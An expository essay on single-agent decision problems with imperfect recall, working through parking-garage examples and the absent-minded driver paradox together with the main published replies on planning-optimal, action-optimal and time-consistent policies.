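# Decision problems with imperfect recall and the value of leaving notes

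## What it means to decide with imperfect recall

A decision problem has imperfect recall if an agent must make a choice after forgetting something it knew earlier. Such problems belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other choices or on chance, and they arise even for a single agent. The mathematician Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and most theorists since then have studied agents that forget nothing, though few real agents are like that. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, remark that most people in the middle of a bridge game no longer remember the complete bidding, although the bidding can matter a good deal to how they should play.

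Forgetting can leave an agent worse off. It can also lead the agent to conclude that its own best plan is wrong when the time comes to carry it out, even though its goals have not changed and it has learned nothing unexpected. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) gives the standard example, an absent-minded driver who cannot tell one highway exit from the next. An example set in a parking garage can introduce the terms needed to state the puzzle exactly.

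### A garage with two levels

A woman drives to work. At the garage entrance, a sign directs her to the upper or the lower level, each with probability one half. She can follow the sign, or drive on and park at an expensive meter in the street. In the evening she has to hurry to an appointment. If the car is at the meter, she walks straight to it, and the day as a whole is worth 6 to her. If it is in the garage, she picks a level from the lobby. The day is worth 10 if she picks the right level and 0 if she picks the wrong one, because she then misses her appointment.

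Theorists draw such a situation as a tree. Each branching is a move, and each path from the root to a tip is one way the day can go. Here the move at the root is a chance event (the sign), and the woman moves at four decision points, two in the morning and two in the evening. The numbers at the six tips are payoffs, and she wants the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

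The problem also includes information sets, which are groups of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when she has to choose. She reads the sign in the morning, so each morning point is its own information set. If she still remembers the sign in the evening, each evening point is also its own information set. If she has forgotten it, the two evening points share one information set, and she has to make one choice for both. She may have an opinion about where the car probably is, but she cannot plan to go up or down depending on where it actually is.

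A policy (the literature says "strategy") is a rule giving an action, or probabilities of actions, for each information set. With a good memory, her best policy is to follow the sign and go back to the same level, for a payoff of 10. If she forgets, following the sign every time leaves her guessing in the lobby, which is worth 5 on average, and taking the meter every time gives 6. She does better to follow the sign only when it points up, take the meter when it points down, and always look on the upper level. Half the time she gets 10 and half the time 6, so the policy is worth 8. She gives up the better parking when the sign points down so that, whenever she is in the lobby, she knows the car is upstairs. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure, in which the best policy takes a sure payoff after one move of chance and continues only after the other.

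### Three things one can forget

Piccione and Rubinstein define an agent's experience at a decision point as the ordered list of information sets it has passed through on the way there, together with the action it took at each. A decision problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience, and imperfect recall otherwise. If two points had different experiences, an agent that remembered its experience could tell them apart, so they would not belong in the same information set.

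In the garage the lists do differ. One reads "sign up, follow, lobby" and the other "sign down, follow, lobby". The woman has forgotten a move of chance.

Now take away the sign, and let her choose the level herself in the morning. If she cannot remember her choice in the evening, her two possible experiences are "entrance, up, lobby" and "entrance, down, lobby", so this is imperfect recall too. But it need not cost her anything. She can resolve to park on the upper level every day and look there every evening, which gives her the full 10. She controls her own move and can settle it in advance, as she cannot with the sign. (Memory in which everything forgotten can be traced to forgetting one's own actions has a name, a-loss recall.)

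In the last case, the car is behind the second landing of a stairwell whose landings look alike. The woman climbs while talking on the phone, and at each landing she cannot tell whether she has already passed one. She gets 10 if she leaves at the second landing, and 0 if she leaves at the first or climbs past both to a locked roof. Her experience is "landing" at the lower landing and "landing, climb, landing" at the upper one, but the two landings form a single information set. An agent who can pass through the same information set twice in one run without knowing it is called absent-minded. Unlike in the other two cases, the woman does not always know how far into her day she is.

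Piccione and Rubinstein add that someone can be absent-minded without forgetting anything in the ordinary sense. A driver at the seventeenth intersection may remember every intersection so far perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth.

Ignorance is also easy to mistake for forgetting. A goalkeeper who has to dive before seeing where the ball will go can't tell two possible situations apart, so they belong to one information set, but the goalkeeper has forgotten nothing. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such a goalkeeper with a forgetful penalty taker, who picks a side before the whistle and picks again just before the kick, when she no longer knows her earlier choice. She scores only if her two choices agree and the goalkeeper goes the other way.

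The distinction is less clear in the formalism than in the examples, because information sets exist only where the agent has a decision to make. If the woman in the garage had no choice in the morning, and just saw the sign and parked as directed, her experience in the lobby would be the same on both paths. The tree would then have perfect recall by definition, even if she had forgotten the sign. In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2021) make a related objection to the standard model. They argue that an information set mixes up what the rules let a player observe with what the player can remember, and that different combinations of rules and memories can produce the same tree.

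### One coin toss or many

A pure policy gives one action for each information set. An agent can also randomise. In a mixed strategy, it tosses a coin once, before the start, to select a pure policy for the whole run. In a behavioural strategy, it tosses a fresh coin each time it reaches an information set.

Under perfect recall, it does not matter whether an agent randomizes with a single toss at the outset or a fresh toss at each decision. Kuhn proved in 1953 that for every policy of the first kind there is one of the second kind that gives every outcome the same probability. Without perfect recall, each kind of policy can produce outcome probabilities that the other cannot.

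In the garage without the sign, the woman can use one coin toss in the morning to choose between "up both times" and "down both times". The car is then on each level half the time, and she always finds it. She cannot achieve both with a fresh toss at each decision. If she parks upstairs with probability p and looks upstairs with probability q, she looks on the wrong level with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. That is zero only when p and q are both 0 or both 1, and then she is not randomising. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has a one-player tree where a single toss likewise produces a pattern of outcomes that fresh tosses cannot. The single toss works only if the woman still knows in the evening how the coin fell. Tewolde and colleagues regard the toss at the outset as a form of memory and therefore leave it out of their analysis, as do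 Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*.

On the stairs, tossing a new coin at every landing does better than tossing one coin at the bottom. There are only two pure policies, always leave and always climb, and both are worth 0, so choosing between them with one toss is also worth 0. If she instead tosses a new coin at every landing and climbs with probability p, she reaches the car when she climbs at the first landing and leaves at the second, which has probability p(1 − p). Her expected payoff is 10p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2.5.

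Surprisingly, tossing a coin can help an agent even when it faces only chance and has no opponent to keep guessing. John Isbell established in 1957 exactly when this can happen, and Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof. Without absent-mindedness, for every policy with fresh randomising there is a pure policy that does at least as well. But for any tree with absent-mindedness, there are payoffs for which some policy with fresh randomising beats every pure one.

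An agent gains nothing by randomizing if no run passes through the same information set more than once. When its behaviour is fixed everywhere except at one information set, its expected payoff is a constant plus an average of the values of the actions available there, weighted by the probabilities the agent gives them. An average is never larger than its largest term, so the agent can always choose the best action there without lowering its expected payoff. It can then do the same at each remaining information set until no randomness is left.

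This breaks down in the stairs example because p enters the calculation twice, once as the chance of climbing and once, through 1 − p, as the chance of leaving. The product p(1 − p) is not a weighted average of its values at p = 0 and p = 1, and it peaks at p = 1/2. For the other half of the result, any tree with absent-mindedness has a path along which the agent takes one action on its first visit to an information set and a different action on a later visit. Suppose the payoff is 1 at the end of that path and 0 everywhere else. No pure policy can reach the payoff of 1, because it takes the same action on every visit, but a policy that gives each action some chance sometimes will.

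Halpern and Pass note that in a problem without absent-mindedness, every policy with fresh tosses is equivalent to one with a single toss at the outset. This gives a second argument for the first half, because the payoff from a single toss is an average over pure policies and so cannot exceed the best of them. Isbell's result still allows an absent-minded agent to do best without randomising. For example, if the car stood behind the first landing, "always leave" would be perfect.

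### One forgetful person, or many people who cannot talk

Isbell interpreted the decision maker as an organisation whose members share the same interests and act on different occasions. Piccione and Rubinstein present this alongside the interpretation used so far, in which the decision maker is one person with a poor memory. Suppose one employee parks the company van in the morning, another fetches it in the evening, and neither can phone the other. Neither has forgotten anything, but the firm as a whole chooses with imperfect recall. A policy is then the set of instructions the firm gives its employees. Absent-mindedness corresponds to a firm that, for simplicity, gives the same instructions to the staff at every landing.

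Both readings have the same trees and payoffs, but they may differ in how much of the plan anyone could revise halfway through. An employee at one landing controls only that landing, whereas a person who changes her mind on the stairs might well expect to think the same thing at the next landing.

Forgetting is common, yet little work on imperfect recall appeared between 1953 and the 1990s, partly because perfect recall is such a convenient assumption. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that fresh randomising has been extremely useful to theorists, that equilibria may fail to exist without perfect recall, and that nearly the whole literature therefore assumes it. For example, Tewolde and colleagues show that the forgetful penalty taker and the goalkeeper have no pair of policies with fresh tosses in which each is a best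 reply to the other. Kuhn's formulation of games also ruled out absent-mindedness from the start.

But missing equilibria cannot explain why problems with a single agent were neglected, since these always have a best policy. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that games with imperfect recall are ambiguous to interpret, and that this is probably why only a handful of papers had dealt with them, including Isbell's and one by Steve Alpern in 1988. This seems right for one-person problems, since under perfect recall theorists don't need to ask when the agent decides or exactly what it controls, because the answers make no difference. Piccione and Rubinstein also concede that economists did not yet have a model that used imperfect recall to clearly explain an economic phenomenon, and they do not offer one. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues mention a further obstacle in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form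 Games* (2024), which is that nobody can predict what people will forget or when. Designers of AI agents can decide what their systems discard, and this is one reason for the renewed interest in imperfect recall.

### What the agent may keep

Most of this literature assumes that even a forgetful agent remembers its policy. Halpern and Pass point out how much depends on this assumption, which usually goes unstated. With perfect recall, an agent that forgot its plan could work out the best policy again, and if several were equally good, any of them would do. In the garage with the sign, the policy "follow it only when it points up, and look upstairs" is worth 8, and so is the mirror-image policy with "down" and "downstairs". Suppose the woman remembers the garage perfectly but not which of the two policies she adopted. Recomputing in the lobby does not help her, because the two policies tie.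 If she foresees this in the morning, the garage is worth only 5 to her, and she will pay for the meter whatever the sign shows. Halpern and Pass likewise conclude that in a tree of this kind, a prudent agent might well take the sure payoff every time.

Battigalli and Generoso compare a friendly game of chess, in which nobody writes down the moves, with a tournament game, in which the players can consult a full log. The pieces move in the same way, but in the friendly game a player knows the earlier moves only by memorising them. Piccione and Rubinstein grant that in practice a decision maker can affect what he remembers, but they assume that he may not use any external device to keep track of information he would otherwise lose. They say they do this to avoid the trade-off between having more memory and the burden of remembering. The assumption rules out a photograph of the parking bay and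 a chalk mark on the first landing. The chalk mark would have raised the value of the climb from 2.5 to 10.

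## The absent-minded driver: two answers to one question

The driver whom Piccione and Rubinstein describe is in much the same position as the woman on the stairs, and he has no chalk either. Late at night he sits in a bar and plans his way home. To get there, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. Home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this before he sets out.

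Both intersections belong to one information set, so the driver's policy only specifies what he does at an intersection. He can decide this in the bar or when he reaches an intersection, and the two answers differ.

### Without a coin

Suppose the driver has no way to randomise. If his policy is to exit, he turns off at the first intersection and gets 0. If his policy is to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. Neither policy takes him home, so he decides to continue.

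Then he comes to an intersection. A driver who always continues passes both intersections on every trip, so he gives probability 1/2 to being at each. If he continues as planned, he will get 1 wherever he is. If he exits, he gets 4 if this is the second intersection and 0 if it is the first, an average of 2, so exiting now looks better than the plan.

A driver who acts on this thought gets 0, because it occurs to him at the first intersection and he exits there. He may also realize that if his policy is to exit, he can't have passed the first intersection, so he must be at it and should continue. But if his policy is to continue, he is again equally likely to be at either intersection, and exiting looks better.

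In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the best-known reply to the puzzle, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) did not find the version without a coin particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that the puzzle appears there in full strength. They argue that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, which may not include a randomising device. That seems fair, since a driver with no coin still has to act at the intersection.

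### With a coin

Now let the driver toss a fresh coin at each intersection, with whatever bias he likes, and let p be the chance that he continues. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p). He reaches the motel if he continues twice, which has probability p². His expected payoff is therefore

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope is 4 − 6p, so the curve peaks at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Deciding by a fair coin would earn him 5/4 on average, which is also more than he gets at the motel. A policy is planning-optimal if it has the highest expected payoff when the agent chooses the whole policy before starting. This driver's only planning-optimal policy is to continue with probability 2/3.

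On the road, the driver first needs a belief about which intersection he is at. Under his plan, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Piccione and Rubinstein set his beliefs by these long-run frequencies, giving the intersections weights of 1 and 2/3. In general, the probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + p), which is 0.6 when p = 2/3.

He now asks whether some other chance of continuing, q, would serve him better from here on. If he is at the first intersection, the whole problem still lies ahead of him, and q is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, he gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing, so q is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. Weighting the two cases by his beliefs gives

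0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

This expression peaks at q = 1/3. As Schwarz (2008) works out in *The Absentminded Driver*, switching to 1/3 looks worth 9/5, against 8/5 for staying at 2/3. So the driver would like to be twice as likely to exit at each intersection as he had planned.

The mismatch does not depend on the exact figure of 0.6, which some theorists dispute. If the driver gives probability α to being at the first intersection, the chance of continuing that looks best to him is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 when that is negative. This equals 2/3 only if α = 1. Even with α = 0.9, he would want to cut his chance of continuing to about 0.61. Halpern and Pass also conclude that, unless the driver is certain of being at the first exit, he should want to change his policy as soon as he reaches the information set.

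### The only policy he would not want to change

It might seem that the driver should simply plan on 1/3 from the start. But his belief depends on his policy. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 seldom reaches the second intersection, so he is 75 percent sure that he is at the first, and then 1/2 looks better than 1/3. If he plans on 1/2, he will want 5/12. Substituting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best-looking replacement turns it into something very simple:

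q = 2/3 − p/2.

The driver will keep his policy when he reconsiders it on the road only if q = p, which means that 3p/2 = 2/3, or p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time-consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches, no change of policy for that point and all later ones looks better. The driver's only time-consistent policy is p = 4/9, which earns 4(4/9) − 3(4/9)² = 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 36/27 (4/3) for his original plan.

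| Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip | Belief in being at the first intersection | Replacement that looks best on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |

So the driver will want to abandon the best policy, and the only policy he would never want to abandon does worse than a fair coin. A driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 but switches to 1/3 whenever he reaches an intersection does worse still. He expects 9/5 when he switches, but over many trips he averages 1, the same as if he drove to the motel every night.

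On the road, the driver judges a new policy using 0.6, a belief that comes from the old one. This follows the definition of time consistency, because the change applies only from now on. If he has already passed an intersection, he passed it under the old policy. But he would have reasoned the same way at that earlier intersection and switched there. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that their criterion is very strong. It assumes that the driver can commit now to what he will do later, which they call a naive expectation for a driver who knows he may revise his plan again.

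The same trouble can arise when the best plan doesn't involve a coin. Piccione and Rubinstein's second example can be told as a longer drive. After the second intersection, the driver comes to a fork that he recognises, but he no longer knows whether he exited or continued at the second intersection. Turning left at the fork gives a payoff of 1 if he continued there, and turning right gives 3 if he exited there. Every other outcome gives 0, including exiting at the first intersection. The best policy is to continue at both intersections and then turn left, for a payoff of 1, and using a coin can't improve on it. Yet when the driver is at an intersection and thinks it equally likely to be either one, exiting and then turning right seems to be worth 1.5.

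### What has changed since the bar

People often abandon good plans, and economists have studied this as time inconsistency. Usually either the person's tastes have changed, as when someone who resolved to save prefers to spend once the money arrives, or the person has learned how some chance move turned out. The woman in the garage with the sign is close to the second case, because she has seen the sign. When it points down, she would rather follow it and look on the lower level in the evening than take the meter as planned, though she may not be able to keep to that change of plan.

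The driver's payoffs are the same on the road as in the bar, and he has learned nothing from any chance event. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that the only thing that has happened since he made the plan is that he has reached an intersection, as he was certain he would. Rabinowicz (2003) writes in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* that the driver's valuation changes because his circumstances have changed, although he expected that change all along. Rabinowicz nonetheless thinks the danger that the driver will abandon his policy is only apparent.

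Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that the driver learns something when he sees an exit. They describe his situation by his final destination and the time, early or late. Seeing an exit rules out the possibility that it is late and he has already turned off into the disastrous area. They count this as information, so they don't consider him inconsistent if he changes his view. Their argument depends on letting him be uncertain in advance about the time as well as his destination. If he asks only whether he will come to an intersection tonight, he learns nothing, because he was always certain to. They also grant that if he could bind himself in the bar, he would pick 2/3 there and regret it on the road, and that neither commitment then seems rational.

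### The same policy at two prices

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, noticed that the driver values the trip more at an intersection than in the bar, even if he keeps to his plan. In the bar, a trip with p = 2/3 is worth 4/3 to him. At an intersection, he gives probability 0.6 to being at the first, where the trip is still worth 4/3, and 0.4 to being at the second, where it is worth 2 because he gets home one time in three and otherwise sleeps at the motel. The average is 0.8 + 0.8 = 8/5. If someone offered him 4/3 to call off the trip, he would consider it a fair price in the bar but refuse it at an intersection.

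One can see where the extra comes from by following him for 900 nights.

- On 300 nights he exits at the first intersection and gets 0.
- On 200 nights he gets home and gets 4.
- On 400 nights he ends up at the motel and gets 1.

The total is 1,200, or 4/3 a night. But he reaches an intersection 1,500 times, because on 600 of those nights he reaches two. If he writes down the night's payoff each time, he records the payoffs of those 600 nights twice and the others once. The entries add up to 2,400, an average of 8/5. The user pengvado gave this explanation in a comment on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). The 8/5 figure is the right one for settling bets that someone offers anew at every intersection, but it counts a trip through both intersections twice although the trip pays only once.

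For any policy, the value on the road is the value in the bar multiplied by 2/(1 + p). A driver with the time-consistent policy, which is to continue with probability 4/9, has no wish to change it, yet he values his trip at 32/27 in the bar and at 64/39, about 1.64, on the road. The driver without a coin values his plan at 1 in both places but still wants to drop it on the road. The change in value and the wish to switch are therefore separate effects, though both come from the driver's uncertainty about where he is.

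Schwarz suggests that a trader could exploit the change in valuation by buying something from the driver before the trip and selling it back to him at the first intersection. For instance, the trader buys the payoff of the trip for 4/3 in the bar and sells it back for 8/5. This works only because the trader knows which intersection it is and the driver does not. If the trader has to make the same offer at every intersection, he sells two claims on each trip that reaches the second intersection, pays out on both, and breaks even on average.

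The valuation shifts even for someone who has no driving decisions to make. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, describes a passenger in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection, whatever he does. Before the trip he gives probability 1/4 to reaching the end of the highway. At an intersection he gives it 1/3. Offered a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car reaches the end, he should refuse at the start, where he would lose $5 on average, and accept at an intersection, where he expects to gain $3.33. Accepting is not a mistake, because someone who buys at every intersection holds two tickets on the trips where tickets are most likely to pay, and makes $5 a trip on average. The note adds a case of ordinary forgetting, without absent-mindedness, in which a probability of 1/3 is certain to become 1/2. Aumann, Hart and Perry insist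 that these shifts have nothing to do with the driver's puzzle, which concerns what the driver plans to do at an intersection and what he does when he is there.

Grove and Halpern argue more generally that, with absent-mindedness, the expected value of a game for a player in the middle of it is not well defined without further assumptions. Under some reasonable assumptions, no time inconsistency arises. Other assumptions support Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations but, in Grove and Halpern's view, also remove the air of paradox.

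### Two principles that collide

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the driver's predicament to two principles that each sound harmless. The first is that a person who has chosen an optimal policy need not check it again when carrying it out, unless his information or preferences have changed. Under this principle, the driver should keep to 2/3, or continue if he has no coin. The second is that a person should always do what maximises his expected payoff given his current beliefs, and under this principle the driver should switch.

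With perfect recall, a policy is planning-optimal if and only if it is time-consistent, so nobody has to choose between the principles. This result does not cover the driver, partly because his beliefs depend on his own conduct. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of expected utility, a person weighs acts against states of the world that do not depend on what he does. For example, carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. But the driver can be at the second intersection only if he continued at the first, and what he did there followed from the same policy that he is now reconsidering. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that one could therefore refuse to apply expected-utility maximisation at such an information set, though they do not commit themselves to this.

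In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein restate the conflict without mentioning a change of mind. In their example, a program takes the three payoffs as input and computes the rational probability of continuing. The driver runs it at every intersection. Before it acts, he must type Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace it for the rest of the trip with a program that continues with some other fixed probability. If the first program computes the rational policy, it seems that he should type Y whatever the alternative. But if its answer is 2/3 and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, typing N has the higher expected payoff for some alternatives, such as 1/3. Typing Y maximises his expected payoff against every alternative only if the program answers 4/9. They add that it is easy to devise a test that 4/9 fails, and the driver's calculation in the bar is one such test.

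Piccione and Rubinstein lean toward committing to the policy that is best in advance. Their original paper calls this "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they also say there that they have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox. After a journal issue full of replies, they described themselves as still confused. Aumann and colleagues argue that there is no paradox, because a driver at one intersection can decide only what he does there.

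## What the driver controls at an intersection

Both camps agree about the highway, the payoffs and the driver's memory, but they disagree about what he may assume he can change when he reconsiders on the road. In Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, he picks a new probability of continuing for this intersection and any later one, and he ends up preferring 1/3 to 2/3. If he can change less than that, he gets a different answer, and most of the proposed solutions are based on a view about how much less he can change.

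### Only the present act

Aumann and colleagues start by observing that a driver at one intersection can determine what he does there, but not what he does at the other. They also observe that whatever reasoning persuades him at one intersection will persuade him at the other, and that he knows this.

Let p be the probability that the driver continues at the current intersection, and q the probability that he continues at the other one. He chooses p but treats q as unaffected by that choice. Using the same long-run frequencies as before, he assigns probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first intersection and q/(1 + q) to being at the second.

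- If he is at the first intersection, he gets something only by continuing. At the next one he will then exit for 4 with probability 1 − q, or continue to the motel for 1. This is worth p(4 − 3q).
- If he is at the second, his choice is worth 4 − 3p, as in the earlier calculation.

Weighting the two cases by his beliefs gives

(4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q).

For a given q, this is a straight line in p with slope (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If q is below 2/3, the line rises and the driver should continue for certain. But he would reason the same way at the other intersection, so q would be 1, which contradicts the assumption. If q is above 2/3, he should exit for certain, so q would be 0, which is also a contradiction. The line is flat only at q = 2/3, where every p has an expected payoff of 8/5. Continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore the only policy he can expect himself to follow without wanting to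 do something else now. Such a policy is action-optimal, which means that it is best at the present decision point, given that the agent follows it everywhere else.

This is limited support, because a driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 is indifferent at an intersection between exiting, continuing and randomizing with any probability. His only reason to follow the plan is that he made it in the bar, though he also has no reason to depart from it.

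The driver without a coin has no action-optimal policy at all, since planning on either act makes the other look better at an intersection.

### Why the best plan passes, and why bad plans can too

Piccione and Rubinstein had worked out the same idea in their original paper, with help from Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. Since Robert Strotz's work in 1956, economists have modelled people with changing tastes as a team of selves, usually with one self for each information set. A single self controlling both intersections would arrive at the time-consistent policy of continuing with probability 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself approach instead gives each visit its own self, who chooses one act and expects the others to keep to the plan.

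In any decision problem with a single agent, every planning-optimal policy is action-optimal, provided that the agent can randomise and sets its beliefs by long-run frequencies. Suppose that at some information set, action B looks better to the agent than action A, which its policy sometimes takes. Shifting a little probability from A to B changes the expected payoff, to a first approximation, by the size of the shift times a sum over the decision points in the set. Each term is the chance of reaching that point times the gain from taking B there instead of A. The agent's beliefs are these chances scaled to add up to 1, so the sum is positive. A small enough shift would therefore raise the expected payoff, which means the original policy was not planning-optimal.

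In the bar, the driver's payoff 4p − 3p² has slope 4 − 6p. On the road, continuing beats exiting by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). At p = q, the second expression is the first divided by 1 + q, the average number of intersections he reaches per trip, so both are zero at 2/3.

The converse is false. In Piccione and Rubinstein's third example, an agent goes left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Going right both times is best, but going left both times is also action-optimal. The garage without the sign works the same way. Suppose the lower level is a longer walk, so parking and looking there makes the day worth 7 instead of 10. A woman who expects to look on the lower level in the evening does best to park there in the morning. In the evening, believing that she parked there, she does best to look there. She would gain 3 by changing both choices but nothing by changing only one. Tewolde and colleagues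 give a similar example.

Even the worst policy can pass the test. Suppose the driver's home is at the end of the highway and worth 2, the first exit leads to an inn worth 1, and the second leads nowhere and is worth 0. If he continues with probability p, he gets 1 − p + 2p² on average, so he should always continue. But a driver who always exits also passes the test, because he expects that if he drove past the first exit, he would take the second. So does a driver who continues with probability 1/4, because he values exiting and continuing equally, at 4/5. His policy averages 7/8 per trip, the lowest average of any policy.

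*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains the gap by treating the expected payoff as a polynomial in the agent's probabilities. A planning-optimal policy maximizes this polynomial. An action-optimal policy only has to satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, which can also hold at a lower local maximum or, as at 1/4, at a local minimum. Maximizing the polynomial is NP-hard, even approximately, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. Finding a point that satisfies the first-order conditions is in a class of problems that theorists believe are easier.

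Aumann, Hart and Perry do not expect action-optimality to find the best plan. They say that an absent-minded person can coordinate his acts only at the planning stage, before he starts out. On this view, the driver in the bar chooses the best plan, and the test on the road only confirms that he has no reason to change it. Letting people revise several choices together would help in some problems and hurt in others. A woman in the garage who could revise her morning and evening choices together would stop using the lower level at once, but a driver who revised his choices at both intersections together would abandon the optimal 2/3.

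Piccione and Rubinstein call the assumptions possible and even plausible, but see no reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem. Aumann and colleagues had described control over a later act as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process would persuade a driver that changing his mind now is a one-off, and no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances at a later intersection. The question is fair, because Aumann and colleagues assume that the same reasoning applies at both intersections, yet they hold q constant while p varies. The usual defence of this is that game theorists always test an equilibrium by asking whether one player would gain from changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

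Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the approach to games with several players. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), a proposer bargains with an absent-minded respondent. The respondent in effect faces a driver's problem, but she doesn't know which one because the payoffs at each point depend on the offers. The policy that is best for her in advance is also optimal at every information set, so the equilibria can be computed without working out what she believes about the date.

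The guarantee that the planning-optimal policy is also action-optimal depends on the assumption that if the agent can't tell point X from point Y when at X, it can't do so at Y either. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who violates this assumption because he recognizes the first intersection, but at the second isn't sure which one he is at. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* (2003) drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the guarantee fails.

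### Two agents in one car

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Itzhak Gilboa argues that an information set should never contain two decision points on the same path, and that the paradox comes from a model that breaks this rule. He replaces the single driver with two agents who share the same payoffs. Each is equally likely to face the first intersection, and neither knows whether he is the first to act. They make no plan in the bar, and each takes the other's behaviour as given.

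Suppose one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability q, and each is equally likely to go first. The expected payoff is p(4 − 3q) if the p-agent goes first and q(4 − 3p) if the other does, so the average is 2p + 2q − 3pq.

This is the formula of Aumann and colleagues in another form. The p-agent acts on a share (1 + q)/2 of the trips. On the rest, the other agent turns off at the first exit and both get 0. Dividing the average by (1 + q)/2 therefore gives the p-agent's expected payoff given that he acts, which is (4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q). *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006) credits Bart Lipman with showing that the two approaches use the same calculation.

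If both agents behave alike, they must each continue with probability 2/3, which earns them 4/3 on average. In another kind of equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. If the agent who continues goes first, the other exits at the second intersection and they earn 4. If he goes second, the car exits at the first intersection and they earn 0. Their average payoff is 2, which the driver can't achieve because he has to use the same strategy at both intersections.

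Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa's game is not the driver's problem. They find it hard to believe that anyone on the highway would think of himself as two selves who are equally likely to act first. They also object that describing the driver as two agents rules out by definition any control over what he does later, and whether he has that control is the point in dispute. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) fully formalizes Gilboa's version and proves that it has perfect recall. This confirms Gilboa's claim that the puzzle disappears in his formulation. It also gives Piccione and Rubinstein some support, since the puzzle disappears because neither agent has forgotten anything, whereas the driver has.

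### A change of plan that leaves no trace

*Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) begins with ordinary forgetting. Its main example has the same structure as the garage with the sign, where the woman is tempted to drop her plan on a morning when the sign points down. She would rather park below and look there in the evening than park at the meter.

Battigalli asks how she could carry this out. In the evening she will be in the lobby, as she would be under the original plan. Nothing there will show that she departed from it, so she will conclude that the car is upstairs, look there and get 0. She therefore does better to pay for the meter. He finds the argument even stronger when the decision maker is a team. If one employee parks and another fetches the car, the second will infer from having to go to the garage that the car is upstairs.

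His rule, constrained time consistency, therefore gives the agent slightly more control than Aumann, Hart and Perry do. When she reconsiders, she may change what she does now and what she will do at information sets that the old plan would never have reached. If she arrives at one of those, she can infer that she has changed course.

The extra control can rule out a policy that is action-optimal. Take the garage without the sign, and suppose the woman plans to use the meter every day and to toss a fair coin if she ever finds herself in the lobby. This policy is action-optimal because, given the coin toss, parking on either level is worth 5 and using the meter is worth 6. Under Battigalli's rule she may also revise what she would do in the lobby, since her plan never takes her there. Parking upstairs and then looking upstairs is worth 10, so the policy fails his test.

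Battigalli proves that every planning-optimal policy satisfies the rule. Poor plans can satisfy it too, and in his example one is worth 3.5 when the best is worth 4. The driver has only one information set, which he is certain to reach, so under the rule he can change only his present act, and he keeps to his planned probability of 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept the rule for teams that communicate badly, but they point out that someone who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the message "open fire". Similarly, a person might forget a long report but remember the conclusion she drew from it, and the woman could forget the sign but remember "downstairs".

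Battigalli holds that a model should include that possibility explicitly, which would make it a different decision problem. Halpern and Pass similarly argue that if the woman can change her plan and remember the new one, she will know in the lobby which level to go to, so the two evening points should not share an information set. Battigalli seems right about the problem as drawn, because the officer has a channel to the artillery that the tree leaves out.

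### Reconsidering only once

Joseph Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997) compares four kinds of time consistency. In one of them, an agent may change any part of its plan, but only on its first visit to an information set. A driver who is reconsidering is then certain that he is at the first intersection. The whole trip lies ahead of him, as it did in the bar, so he again arrives at 2/3.

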